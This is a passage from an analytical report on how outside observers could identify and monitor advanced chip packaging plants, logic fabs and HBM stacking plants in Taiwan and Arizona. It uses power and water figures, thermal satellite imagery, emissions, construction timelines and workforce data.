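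For comparison, Taiwan News reports that TSMC's third fab in Kaohsiung, part of a complex for 2-nanometre chips, has received environmental approval. The fab would draw 210 megawatts at peak on a site of about 17 hectares.

| | Chiayi Phase 2 (packaging) | Third Kaohsiung fab (logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned power | 338 MW | 210 MW at peak |
| TSMC plants | 3 | 1 |
| Power per plant | up to 113 MW | 210 MW |
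| Land | 41.7 ha for production, 89.6 ha in all | 17 ha |
| Power per m² of production land | about 810 W | about 1,240 W |

On these figures, the fab needs nearly twice as much power as a packaging plant, and about 1.5 times as much per square metre of production land. Both ratios are too small for an analyst to identify a plant's type from its power supply alone. A packaging plant of twice the usual size would need about as much power as the fab.

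Chiayi may also need more power than a typical packaging plant. 吳 reports in *嘉科二期要引進台積電SoIC先進封裝 環評初審通過拚2031年完工* that the site will house SoIC, which TSMC classes as front-end, as well as CoWoS. According to SemiVision Research, the largest CoWoS packages in production in 2026 are about 5.5 times the reticle limit in area, and TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 with about ten large computing chips and up to twenty memory stacks. Each of these larger packages will take more machine time than a current one, so a plant designed for them may need more power than today's CoWoS lines.

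Chiayi could need more power than the Kaohsiung fab per square metre of floor, even though it needs less per square metre of land. Neither article gives the floor area, so these estimates use the ratios of floor to land at other sites. If the Kaohsiung fab has 2.3 square metres of floor for each square metre of land, as TSMC planned for Fab 18, it needs about 540 watts per square metre of floor. Chiayi would need about 350 watts at the same ratio, but about 1,350 watts at a ratio of 0.6, as at Amkor's plant in Vietnam. TSMC probably builds more densely than Amkor, but the plans do not show by how much.

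The gap disappears at the level of whole parks. Taipower, Taiwan's state electricity company, expects the science parks of greater Tainan to need 8,000 megawatts on about 20 square kilometres, according to 聯合新聞網's *「大南科」用電估800萬瓩、密度世界第一 台電投入1,096億穩定供電*. That is 400 watts per square metre, which Taipower calls the highest density in the world. The plan for Chiayi Phase 2 comes to 377 watts per square metre of the whole site. The Tainan parks contain TSMC's largest fabs but also tenants that use less power, and the forecast includes undeveloped land. Dividing a new substation's capacity by the area of the park around it would still give almost the same answer for both.

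### Peak demand, average use and energy per wafer

Planning figures show how much power a developer asks the grid to be able to supply. A plant can run well below that level for years while crews install machines and customers place orders. Taiwan News, reporting on the review of the Kaohsiung fab, gives annual consumption of about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours. This is probably the 210-megawatt peak multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, which comes to 1.84 billion kilowatt-hours, so it is not independent evidence of average use.

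*Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (Wu, Hua and Ding, 2025) assumes that Google's data centres use about 70% of their power capacity on average. At that share, a Chiayi plant would average 79 megawatts and the Kaohsiung fab 147 megawatts, but nothing in the plans supports applying a data-centre figure to either.

Energy per wafer is power multiplied by hours and divided by the number of wafers, but TSMC has not published the wafer capacity of either site. Fab 18 is a rough guide for logic, with 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in each phase that makes 3-nanometre chips. At that rate, a 210-megawatt fab running at full load would use 5.1 to 7.7 megawatt-hours per wafer. For packaging, Zhunan's advertised capacity works out to about 83,000 wafers a month, including lightly processed ones. A plant drawing 113 megawatts would use about 1 megawatt-hour per wafer at that volume and about 4 at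 20,000 wafers a month.

All of these estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the plants draw their full planned power all the time. Based on them, a logic wafer appears to need more energy than a packaged wafer, though the difference could be anywhere from slightly more to almost eight times as much.

The estimates are more useful for judging scale. At these rates, packaging 100,000 two-chip accelerators a year (about 520 interposer wafers a month) would take 0.7 to 2.9 megawatts. Making their logic chips (about 380 wafers a month) would take another 2.7 to 4.0 megawatts, excluding memory. Teague and colleagues estimate that running 100,000 H100s takes about 150 megawatts, including servers and network switches. Running 100,000 new accelerators would therefore draw at least twenty times as much power as packaging them and making their logic chips over a year, so power demand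 is a much stronger sign of chip use than of chip manufacture.

### Water intake and water use

The planned water supply for Chiayi Phase 2 is 34,000 tonnes a day of desalinated seawater, 5,000 of reclaimed wastewater and 1,000 from the domestic supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *攸關台積封測廠！嘉科二期環評初審過關*. At first, the site will rely entirely on tap water. 聯合新聞網's *未來AI晶片先進封裝基地 嘉科二期環評過關* reports that desalinated water will enter the supply from 2032, and that the head of the science park administration said it was not yet pure enough for direct use in production. The main records of the plant's water use will therefore move from one supplier to another even if its consumption stays the same.

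Kaohsiung's figures are harder to assign to a building because the city government (高雄市政府) lists 105,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day for TSMC without dividing it among the company's fabs. Three fabs would average 35,000 tonnes each. The average would fall to the 13,300 tonnes of a Chiayi plant only if about eight fabs shared the water. The comparison supports SemiVision Research's view that logic fabs use more water, although neither figure is a meter reading.

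Recycling makes it harder to estimate a plant's output from its water intake. TSMC reports that its fabs use each drop of water 3.5 times. If the Chiayi plants matched this, an intake of 40,000 tonnes a day would support 140,000 tonnes of daily use. A plant that improved its recycling could process more wafers without taking in more water. Roussilhe and colleagues also found that companies often don't clearly distinguish water use from net water consumption in their reports, and rarely explain whether the water is tap or recycled.

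Wu and colleagues define withdrawal as all the water a site takes from its sources, including what it later discharges, and consumption as the part that does not return to the local environment, mainly because it evaporates. Heat limits how much of Chiayi's intake can evaporate in cooling towers. Evaporating one kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so each megawatt of heat can evaporate about 36 tonnes a day. At 338 megawatts, the limit is about 12,000 tonnes a day. At least two-thirds of the planned intake must therefore leave in some other way, almost all of it as wastewater.

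This ratio distinguishes chip plants from data centres. Chiayi's plan allows nearly 120 tonnes of water a day for each megawatt. A data centre that removed all its heat through cooling towers would need 36 tonnes to replace what evaporates, plus somewhat more to flush salt out of the towers. Data centres can still use a lot of water. Wu and colleagues cite a Google site in Iowa that consumed 3.7 million cubic metres in a year, or about 10,000 tonnes a day. That is almost as much as a Chiayi plant takes in, but most of the data centre's water evaporates.

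### Why the heat does not show on the roof

Nearly all the electricity that enters a plant turns into heat, and only a negligible amount of the energy stays in chemical bonds and finished metal layers. The heat must leave the site as fast as the electricity arrives, or the building will keep getting hotter.

If buildings cover half of the production land at each site, a Chiayi plant would have about 69,000 square metres of roof and a load of 1,600 watts per square metre of roof. The Kaohsiung fab would have 85,000 square metres of roof and a load of about 2,500 watts per square metre. Each plant would release more heat per square metre of roof than direct midday sunlight delivers, which is about 1,000 watts.

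The cooling system carries that heat elsewhere, so little of it warms the roof. If all of it passed evenly through the roof at Chiayi, the surface would have to be about 100°C hotter than its surroundings, because a surface sheds roughly 15 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than the air. A satellite would almost certainly detect that. An insulated roof, however, might let through only 0.3 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If the space below were 10°C warmer than the air, 3 watts would reach each square metre and warm the surface by 0.2°C. A roof that absorbs half of the midday sunlight takes in more than a hundred times as much heat from the sun.

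Cooling towers are easier to observe because they concentrate the heat, although most of it leaves as vapour and does little to warm the tower. An analyst can count the fans in an ordinary high-resolution image and use their size to estimate the largest load the plant can handle. Designers often install spare towers for maintenance and hot weather, so the number of towers is evidence of capacity rather than current use. In cool, humid weather, the vapour may form visible plumes, which are evidence that at least some of the towers are running.

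The thermal band of Landsat 8, a public American satellite, has cells about 100 metres wide, or 10,000 square metres each. A Chiayi plant's roof would fill about seven cells. If its cooling towers covered 2,000 square metres and appeared 10°C warmer than the ground, they would fill a fifth of one cell and raise its average temperature by about 2°C. If the towers were split evenly between two cells, each cell would warm by only about 1°C. On a sunny afternoon, the surrounding roofs and car parks could be hotter than the towers, so a night-time or winter image would be more useful.

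### Telling a running plant from an idle one

Published tests on other industries give some idea of what thermal images can do. In *FusionNet*, Voulgaris (2025) trained an image classifier to find Chinese cement plants in Landsat 8 data. Cement kilns exceed 900°C and can reach 1,450°C, much hotter than anything in a packaging plant. The classifier compared square-kilometre images of 899 plant locations with two to three thousand images of other land. The data came from two Januaries and an April, and winter gave the best thermal contrast.

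The best accuracy was 90.6%. Cement plants made up about a quarter of the images in the relevant set, so a program that labeled every image "no plant" would score about 76% if the test images had the same proportions. The strongest single input was a ratio of two short-wave infrared bands, which varies with minerals and moisture in the ground, rather than heat. Voulgaris attributes the contrast partly to changes that years of heat cause in the soil. Such changes could remain after a plant closed, so they are poor evidence that a plant is running. The test also covered only whether an image contained a cement plant, and did not compare running plants with idle ones.

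Sharper thermal images may do better. In 2023 the British company Satellite Vu launched what Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes as the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite. Stanford researchers used its images, optical images and open sources to conclude that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. With cells 4 metres wide, a cooling area of 2,000 square metres would fill about 125 cells instead of a fifth of one coarser cell, and an analyst could see which towers were warm. But Stanford HAI's summary gives no error rate, and a single reactor is a much easier case than a chip factory because it produces little heat when it is off.

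A chip factory that has stopped production may still run its fans, pumps and chillers to protect the cleanroom and the machines. If its load fell by 30% and the warmth of the towers fell in proportion, the 2°C difference in the Landsat example would shrink to 1.4°C. A change in wind or humidity between two images could have a similar effect. Thermal images could plausibly show a complete shutdown, but they are unlikely to show a one-third cut in output, and would show even less about a switch from one product to another.

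A plant could also release its heat without using a cooling tower. Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres drawing 150 to 200 megawatts and judged that satellites were unlikely to detect their heat outside shallow, calm water. A coastal plant that pumped its waste heat into the sea might be similarly hard to see in thermal images, though the construction of its intake and outlet pipes could attract attention.

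### Power lines and utility records

A large electrical connection is visible early. Taipower's plan for greater Tainan includes two new main substations, others near the industrial areas, and a 345-kilovolt line from the Hsinta power station, costing about NT$110 billion in total. An analyst can follow overhead lines in satellite images and count the transformers in an outdoor substation. Underground cables and indoor substations are harder to assess.

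A three-phase circuit can carry √3 × V × I of power, where V is the voltage between the wires and I is the current in each. At 161 kilovolts and 1,000 amperes, that is about 279 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 279 megawatts for a well-balanced load, enough to supply the Kaohsiung fab or two Chiayi plants. A chip factory also needs a second circuit in case the first fails, so an analyst who adds up the capacity of all the lines could overestimate the factory's load by a factor of two or more.

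Meter readings would be much better, because monthly electricity data could show when machines began to arrive, when production grew and whether a declared shutdown had happened. In their survey of 16 Taiwanese companies from 2015 to 2020, Roussilhe and colleagues found a strong correlation between the volume of components and the environmental footprint. Electricity use grew by 8.9% a year and water use by 6.1%. This supports using utility records to follow an industry over several years. It is weaker support for tracking one packaging plant from month to month, because the survey excluded packaging and much of the growth came from new fabs.

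Taiwan's public reviews give outsiders an unusual amount of warning about new fabs. Taipei Times (2023) reported that an expansion for a 2-nanometre fab in Taichung had gone through a year and a half of reviews because residents and the city government worried about water and electricity. The state water and power companies promised the fab would not cause shortages. By the time construction started, anyone who had followed the reviews knew where the fab would be and roughly what it would make. A government that wanted to keep a plant secret would hold no such reviews, so an outsider would need a source inside the utility to learn about it this way.

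### Wastewater, gases and deliveries

Wastewater chemistry can distinguish processes that look alike from above. Copper from plating and fine silicon from grinding would suggest packaging, while a logic fab should release more fluoride because it uses hydrofluoric acid in many cleaning and etching steps. The difference is a matter of degree, since logic fabs also plate copper and packaging plants that make TSVs also use fluorine chemistry. Treatment removes much of the evidence before the water leaves the site.

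Shared infrastructure makes individual plants even harder to observe. According to 于, the Chiayi park is building its own wastewater plant and water reservoirs alongside the factories. Samples from the park's outlet would contain waste from every tenant, including the Phase 1 plants if they share the outlet. To learn what one building discharges, an inspector would need a sample from its own drain, upstream of the shared wastewater plant.

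Fluorinated gases are another sign of plasma processing. *ForgetMeNot* (Basu Roy, Kanakagiri and colleagues, 2025) follows them through chip production, where manufacturers use gases such as carbon tetrafluoride and nitrogen trifluoride to etch patterns and clean the inside of machines. The steps it lists also include wafer thinning and via etching, which take place in some packaging plants. Detecting these gases therefore does not prove that a building is a fab, but the quantity might, since a logic wafer needs far more of these steps.

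The masses of gas are small. Basu Roy and colleagues give sulphur hexafluoride a warming effect 25,200 times that of carbon dioxide. A plant could therefore report emissions equivalent to 25,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide after releasing one tonne of the gas in a year, or less than 3 kilograms a day. To detect it, an inspector would probably have to sample the air near the plant or in its stacks. Sulphur hexafluoride is also weak evidence by itself because electricity companies use it in high-voltage switches, including those that serve data centres.

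Public records can help where they exist. Basu Roy and colleagues used American emissions data to calibrate a model of fluorinated gas emissions, and report that its estimates came within 5% of measured values across the facilities they checked. The model requires details of each plant's gas use, cleaning practices and abatement equipment, which destroys or captures the gas before it escapes. An outsider with only the emissions figure could not tell a plant with small output and poor abatement from one with large output and good abatement.

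Solvent vapour is a less specific signature. 吳 reports that reviewers of Chiayi Phase 2 asked the developer to reassess the expected increases in fine particles and volatile organic compounds. Photoresists, adhesives and cleaning fluids can release volatile organic compounds in a packaging plant, but also in a logic fab, a display factory or a printing works.

Deliveries are more informative because a CoWoS plant needs underfill, package substrates, temporary adhesives and finished memory stacks. A logic fab needs few or none of these, but uses much more of the gases and acids for making transistors. Satellite images don't show what lorries carry, so an observer would need customs data, suppliers' invoices or access to the loading dock. This information could identify the type of plant and might help estimate its output, because each accelerator package needs one substrate.

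### Separating packaging from data centres, displays and electronics

An observer also has to distinguish a CoWoS plant from factories outside the chip supply chain. The ratings below are judgements, based on what the processes require, about how well each signature would separate a CoWoS plant from four alternatives. Measured loads for display plants and ordinary electronics factories could change some of the ratings.

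| Signature | Access needed | Data centre | Display plant | Electronics assembly | Logic fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers and heat | Satellite | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Power per m² of roof | Utility records, or an estimate from cooling equipment | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Water per megawatt | Utility records | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Wastewater chemistry | Sample from the plant's own drain | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
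| Fluorinated gases | Local air samples or stack records | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Material deliveries | Supplier or customs records | Good | Good | Fair | Good |

Power density distinguishes a packaging plant from an AI data centre only if the data centre is compact. In Koopmanschap and Barten's example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws 5,000 watts per square metre of building, about three times the estimate for a Chiayi plant. An older data centre with more space between its racks could have the same power density as the packaging plant. Water is the better test, since a data centre has no wafers to rinse and little reason to discharge large amounts of wastewater.

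Display factories are the hardest non-chip plants to rule out. They deposit, pattern and etch thin films on large sheets of glass, so they need cleanrooms, plasma tools, rinse water and many of the same gases. They also receive glass sheets and liquid-crystal materials, which a CoWoS plant doesn't use, but satellite images can't show these goods once they are inside a lorry.

An ordinary electronics factory, which solders finished chips onto circuit boards, should have a much lower electrical load and fewer exhaust scrubbers than an advanced packaging plant. Its ovens and air conditioning produce heat, but it has little need for vacuum pumps or ultrapure water. Night-time thermal images may help distinguish the two, because a factory that works one or two shifts cools down after the last one, while a CoWoS plant normally runs around the clock. A factory that also makes the circuit boards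 is more like a packaging plant, since it plates copper and produces similar wastewater.

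## Construction time and workforce

A plant is easiest to observe while it is under construction. For a year or more, its foundations and steel frame are visible to satellites, and hundreds or thousands of construction workers travel to the site. If a packaging plant took much less time to build than a fab, or needed far fewer workers, outsiders would have fewer chances to notice it.

### What each building stage shows

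The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow at a data centre, from site clearing to the installation of cooling equipment and substations. A chip plant goes through much the same stages, then tool move-in and first output. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how the two kinds of plant differ.

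| Stage | What repeated images show | Help in telling packaging from a fab |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Bare soil, fences, access roads, site offices | None |
| Foundations | Depth of the excavation, extent of the slab, column positions | Some: a deep level under the future cleanroom suggests wafer processing |
| Steel | Number and height of floors, distance between columns | The best structural evidence |
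| Enclosure | Roof and walls, which hide the interior | Little |
| Utilities | Chillers, scrubbers, tanks, substation | Some: many scrubbers and a large gas yard suggest a fab |
| Tool move-in | Lorries, cranes and crates at the loading docks | Little from images, a lot from delivery records |
| First output | Plumes, regular traffic, fuller car parks | Little |

An analyst dates each stage by finding the last image without it and the first image with it. The true date lies between the two.

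Observers may first be able to tell a packaging plant from a fab when the foundations and steel frame are visible, because a low frame with no deep lower level would be evidence against a leading-edge fab. Floors and outer walls soon block this view. At TSMC's newest fab site in Taichung, builders had finished the first steel frame and begun adding floors and outer walls within 11 months of starting work.

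Observers usually can't firmly identify a plant as a fab or a packaging plant until its tools are moved in. Even then, they depend more on records than on satellite images, which show the tools only as crates. A recorded delivery of EUV machines from ASML would rule out an ordinary packaging plant, while a delivery of bonding and moulding machines would point towards packaging.

### The Chiayi packaging plants

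TSMC's site at Chiayi is the best-documented recent case of a CoWoS-class plant built on a greenfield site. In March 2024 Taiwan's vice premier announced two plants there, with construction to start in May and finish in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2024). Work started on time but stopped within weeks, when builders found suspected archaeological remains. Production was planned to start in 2028 (Taipei Times, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allowed to proceed with building CoWoS facility after archeological discovery* reports that the authorities later cleared both buildings for construction.

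Construction was interrupted again the next year. A contractor's worker died on 26 May 2025, and TSMC halted all construction at the plant, as Focus Taiwan's *Worker dies in construction accident at TSMC southern plant* (2025) reported. Two weeks later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Delays Equipment Move-In at AP7 Advanced Packaging Facility* (2025) reported that suppliers had been told tool move-in would be delayed from the third quarter to the fourth. *TSMC issues official response regarding heavy rain floods at Chiayi AP7 plant* (Chen and Chen, 2025) described knee-deep water on parts of the site in July and another pause in work. By September, market rumours claimed that TSMC had stopped work on the second plant and was sending its equipment to Arizona. TSMC replied that its plans in Taiwan had not changed (TrendForce, 2025).

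Tools began to arrive in December 2025. 聯合新聞網 (UDN) reported that TSMC told reporters touring the site in January 2026 that it had been a sugar-cane field two years earlier. Focus Taiwan dates mass production to June 2026. The first plant therefore took 19 months from the start of work to tool move-in and another six to mass production, for a total of 25 months including the stoppages.

Reports differ on what "mass production" covers. Focus Taiwan applies the term to both plants, but AsiaOne reports that only the first had started by 12 July and that the second would follow soon. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, by Qin and Yang, also describes only one plant as producing. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* (2026), reports that crews were still installing tools in both plants, with stable volume due in 2027. These accounts are compatible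 if a first line was running while crews fitted out the rest of the building, so June 2026 is a reasonable date for the first plant's first output but not for full capacity.

Wallstreetcn adds that equipment makers expect the site to begin mainly with a packaging method for Apple's processors and to add SoIC and CoWoS later. If they are right, the plant started mainly with packaging for Apple, although most coverage links it to AI demand.

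Construction of the second phase officially began on 12 July 2026, although Wallstreetcn dates work on the third plant to June. Reports differ on how many plants TSMC will add. CNA's *嘉科二期台積電再設3座廠 打造全球先進封裝重鎮* (2026) gives three, as do CNA's English service, Focus Taiwan, and The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. The Taipei Times reports that the environmental plan also provides for three more. AsiaOne quotes the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, as saying that the phase "will include a third and fourth plant", and Qin and Yang also count two. Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC has mentioned a third and a fourth plant and room for later expansion. The most likely explanation is that the site has space for three new plants and TSMC has so far scheduled two. Chiayi would then have four plants at first and could later have five.

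The 2031 completion date applies to the whole site, including roads and utilities. The Next Web notes that Wu gave no timetable for the new plants and that TSMC had not published its own statement. If the third plant took as long as the first, it would begin production around August 2028.

### Separating the plant from the country

The packaging plant in Chiayi took 25 months, less than TSMC's first fab in Arizona, but the two differ in country as well as type. It is fairer to compare packaging plants with fabs in the same place.

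| Plant | Type | Start | First production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Chiayi, first plant | Packaging | May 2024 | June 2026 | 25 months |
| TSMC Taichung, first 1.4 nm fab | Logic | October 2025 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 21–26 months |
| ASE K18B, Kaohsiung | Packaging | Announced 2025 | First quarter of 2028 (planned) | 2–3 years from announcement |
| Amkor Arizona, first plant | Packaging | October 2025 | Early 2028 (planned) | 27–29 months |
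| TSMC Arizona, first fab | Logic | Announced 2020 | 2025, on the schedule of July 2023 | about 5 years from announcement |

According to UDN's *台積電1.4奈米廠拚提前量產 中科二期四座新廠明年起接棒投產*, builders should finish the first Taichung fab early in 2027, and machine trials should start in April, 18 months after work began. Production would start well before the original target of 2028. A fab for TSMC's most advanced chips would thus take about as long to build as the Chiayi packaging plant, which lost time to archaeology, accidents and a flood. Without those stoppages, Chiayi might have been quicker, but probably by months rather than years.

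Other Taiwanese fabs have taken somewhat longer. TSMC received building permits for its first two fabs in Kaohsiung in September 2022, according to a company planning paper marked "TSMC Secret" on the city government's website. Reuters' *TSMC affirms commitment to Taiwan with new domestic fab amid overseas expansion* describes a newly built 2-nanometre fab at the site in March 2025, about 30 months later.

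Both logic fabs and packaging plants look slower to build in Arizona. TSMC postponed its planned start of production there from late 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers, Fortune (2023) reported. DIGITIMES's *魏哲家涕淚終緩 台積電美國廠P2、P3、AP1進機時程首曝光* (2026) describes five years of building before the project reached a new stage, with the first fab in production and contributing to profits. Amkor expects to finish its Arizona packaging building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to 3D InCites. Even if Amkor meets that schedule, it will take two to four months longer than Chiayi did.

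The Arizona fab was TSMC's first project of this kind in the United States, so inexperience there may explain part of the delay. TSMC's second Arizona fab is running slightly ahead of plan. UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that the building is complete, crews are installing tools, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027.

ASE's K18B plant is a useful comparison because ASE is the largest OSAT and does not run leading-edge fabs. 3D InCites reports that the plant will cost $578.6 million and offer CoWoS packaging and final testing. K18B's schedule suggests that a contract packager starting with a new building doesn't build much faster than TSMC. A company can save much of this time by moving into an existing building.

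On this evidence, construction time differs more between Taiwan and Arizona than between packaging plants and fabs within Taiwan. An observer who saw a plant go from bare ground to production in two years could not conclude that it was a packaging plant.

### How many usable images a building period allows

The number of usable images is the construction time divided by the days between satellite passes, multiplied by the share of passes with a clear view. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days and provide free images with pixels 10 metres wide. A buyer could also order a sharper commercial image every week. The table uses assumed clear-view shares of 30% for Taiwan and 70% for Arizona.

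| Period | Length | Free images, every 5 days | Sharper images, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiayi, start to tool move-in | 19 months | 35 | 25 |
| Chiayi, tool move-in to production | 6 months | 11 | 8 |
| Taichung fab, start to machine trials | 18 months | 33 | 23 |
| Amkor Arizona, start to finished building | 20 months | 85 | 61 |

Even in a cloudy place, an analyst would get a clear, free satellite image about every 17 days on average, which is frequent enough to date the main stages of construction to within a few weeks. The number of images would be almost the same for the packaging plant and the fab in Taiwan.

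If each pass had an independent 30% chance of a clear view, about one month in eight would bring no usable image. In a rainy season with only 10% of passes clear, more than half of all months would bring none. Because clouds linger for days, long gaps are more likely than they would be if passes were independent. An analyst could miss the few weeks when a foundation is open. Radar satellites can image a site through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret.

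Monitoring a plant costs little once an observer knows where it is. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, the 25 weekly images of Chiayi would cost $25,000. Searching for an unknown plant costs much more. Imaging all 36,000 square kilometres of Taiwan once would cost about $540,000 at the study's lowest price of about $15 per square kilometre. An observer could instead look for large clearings in free images, though many of those will turn out to be warehouses or housing.

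### Checking announced dates against images

The Federation of American Scientists' study compared public claims about two data centres with images of the sites. It tested a construction timetable at only one, the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, which supports the claim.

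Khazna next claimed, on 21 April 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Images from the summer suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, then changed this to December 2026 for an initial phase.

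The other case, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, shows how images can be used to check compliance with a permit. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The study also estimated the capacity of a new substation at about 150 megawatts, based on its similarity in size to another substation. The local utility had announced the same figure.

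One site is weak evidence about announced timetables in general, but Chiayi supports the same caution. Khazna's dates were too early, whereas TrendForce was still reporting in September 2025 that both Chiayi plants would begin mass production in 2028, and the first began only nine months after that report. A verifier who used the published date to plan an inspection for 2028 would have missed about two years of output.

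Satellite images are also hard to interpret without other evidence. At Ajman, fenced yards and storage units were visible in May 2024, five months before the announcement, but at the time they could have belonged to almost any building project. The analyst identified them by looking back after Khazna had named the site. According to the study, satellite images are better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch or tracking work inside them. The same is probably true of chip plants.

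### Builders and permanent staff

According to UDN, nearly 2,000 builders were working day and night at the Taichung site in September 2026, when the first fab had its steel frame and the second was at the foundation stage. TSMC claims more than 23,500 construction jobs across the eight phases of Fab 18, or about 2,900 per phase, in *台積公司舉辦 3奈米量產暨擴廠典禮 締造先進製程重要里程碑* (2022). The total probably covers jobs over several years rather than a peak crew. The reports on Chiayi give no crew size. A packaging plant has less gas and chemical pipework than a fab with the same cleanroom area, so it should need fewer pipefitters, but it should need a similar number of people to erect the frame and fit out the cleanroom.

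The two kinds of plant also share specialist contractors. UDN's account of the Chiayi tour names executives from United Integrated Services and Marketech, which also fit out fabs. Their presence suggests a cleanroom but does not show whether it is for packaging or logic fabrication.

Permanent staff numbers are easier to compare.

| Site | Type | Expected jobs | Plants | Jobs per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
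| Chiayi, both phases | Packaging | over 9,000 | 4 | about 2,300 |
| Taichung, 1.4 nm | Logic | 9,000–10,000 | 4 | 2,250–2,500 |
| Fab 18, Tainan | Logic | over 11,300 | 8 phases | about 1,400 |

The Chiayi figure covers all four plants, although some coverage attributes it to the new phase alone. SemiVision Research traces the confusion to reports that mix figures for one phase with figures for both. The second phase should add about 3,500 jobs, and the Taipei Times puts the total for the whole park, including other companies, at more than 9,200. That leaves about 5,700 for the first phase, almost twice the 3,000 that the vice premier promised in 2024. The later estimate may count more employers, or the plants may have grown.

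These figures are forecasts by officials and companies that want to advertise new jobs, but they are good enough to show that a large packaging site can employ as many people as a group of leading-edge fabs. Headcount is therefore poor evidence of a plant's type. Reuters gives 7,000 jobs for TSMC's Kaohsiung fab, which would mean that headcount varies more among fabs than between fabs and packaging plants.

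Many of a plant's workers arrive before it ships its first product. TSMC has applied to build two temporary offices at Taichung by April 2027 for more than 5,400 operating staff and contractors. UDN treats the offices as a sign that machine trials will start that month. An analyst could see such offices in a high-resolution image, and their completion might help date tool installation when the tools can't be seen.

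#### What the workforce reveals

An observer can learn more about a plant from the skills it hires for than from its staff numbers. SemiVision Research expects Chiayi to need engineers for processes, equipment, materials, quality, testing, automation and facilities. Fabs use most of the same job titles, so an observer would have to read the details of a recruitment notice. A request for experience with EUV lithography or transistor design suggests a fab, while one for experience with chip bonding, underfill or warping in large packages suggests packaging. An employer that wanted to conceal the plant could leave out these details or recruit privately, but it would still be hiring from a small group of specialists who often know one another.

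Commuter traffic can be conspicuous. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a drive near the company's Japanese plant had gone from 10 or 15 minutes to almost an hour (Fortune, 2025). TSMC delayed its second fab there because of the traffic. Car parks are easier to measure from above than traffic. If half of a plant's 2,300 staff were on site during the day and each came by car, they would need about 3 hectares of parking at 25 square metres a car. Scooters, buses and company dormitories would reduce the area needed. A full car park shows that people are at work, but not what they are making.

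Housing changes more slowly. National Cheng Kung University's *打造共享共榮的永續大南方* (2025), a presentation on the effects of industry in southern Taiwan, quotes a village head who blames the Tainan science park for soaring property prices. A young farmers' leader describes how another irrigation pond was filled to build homes for the park's workers. Satellite images can show a filled pond and new blocks of flats, and property records show the prices. These signs would help an observer notice that a large employer had arrived in a rural district, but they would be of little use in Tainan itself, where another 2,000 jobs would have barely any visible effect.

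A large staff also means many potential whistleblowers. If each employee independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a secret plant in any given year, the chance of at least one report from 2,300 employees would be about 21% in a year and 68% over five years. With 300 employees, it would be 3% and 14%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and a state that vetted its workers and punished their families could make it far lower. A builder may also believe that the hall is for ordinary electronics, but the engineers who install the bonding machines and load the memory stacks would know what the plant makes.

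## Plants that stack high-bandwidth memory

The memory stacks that a CoWoS plant receives come from separate stacking plants, which use many of the same machines, so an outsider could easily mistake one kind of plant for the other. But a stacking plant also needs a steady supply of DRAM wafers, which come from fabs that look much like logic fabs from outside. An observer who cannot identify a stacking line might therefore start from the DRAM fab and trace where its wafers go.

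### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM chips on top of a base die, a logic chip that connects the memory to the processor, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains. Kwon (2026) reports in *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* that Micron announced volume production of a 12-layer HBM4 stack in March 2026 and is sending customers 16-layer samples.

Production starts in the DRAM fab, which builds the memory circuits. HBM makers normally use the via-middle flow, so the fab also etches the TSVs and fills them with copper before it adds the upper wiring. The remaining steps can take place elsewhere. Machines plate microbumps onto the front of the wafer, then glue the wafer face-down to a stiff carrier to keep it from breaking during grinding. They grind the silicon from about 775 micrometres down to about 30 to 50, etch the back until the ends of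 the vias stick out, and add contacts to those ends with coarse lithography and plating.

The plant then tests the chips, cuts the wafer, and stacks the good chips on a wafer of base dies. It bonds the layers, moulds resin around them, cuts the stacks apart, and tests each stack.

| Step | Usual place | Could a separate plant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory circuits | DRAM fab | No |
| TSVs | DRAM fab | Only in a via-last flow |
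| Microbumps | Stacking plant | Yes |
| Thinning and back-side contacts | Stacking plant | Yes |
| Wafer test | DRAM fab or stacking plant | Yes |
| Cutting, stacking, bonding and moulding | Stacking plant | Yes |
| Final test | Stacking plant | Yes |

SK hynix is building a plant of this kind in West Lafayette, Indiana. In *SK & Project Overview* (2025), a leaflet for residents, the company says that the wafers will come from Korea and that the plant will perform 20% as many process steps as a front-end fab. It does not say whether the wafers will already contain TSVs.

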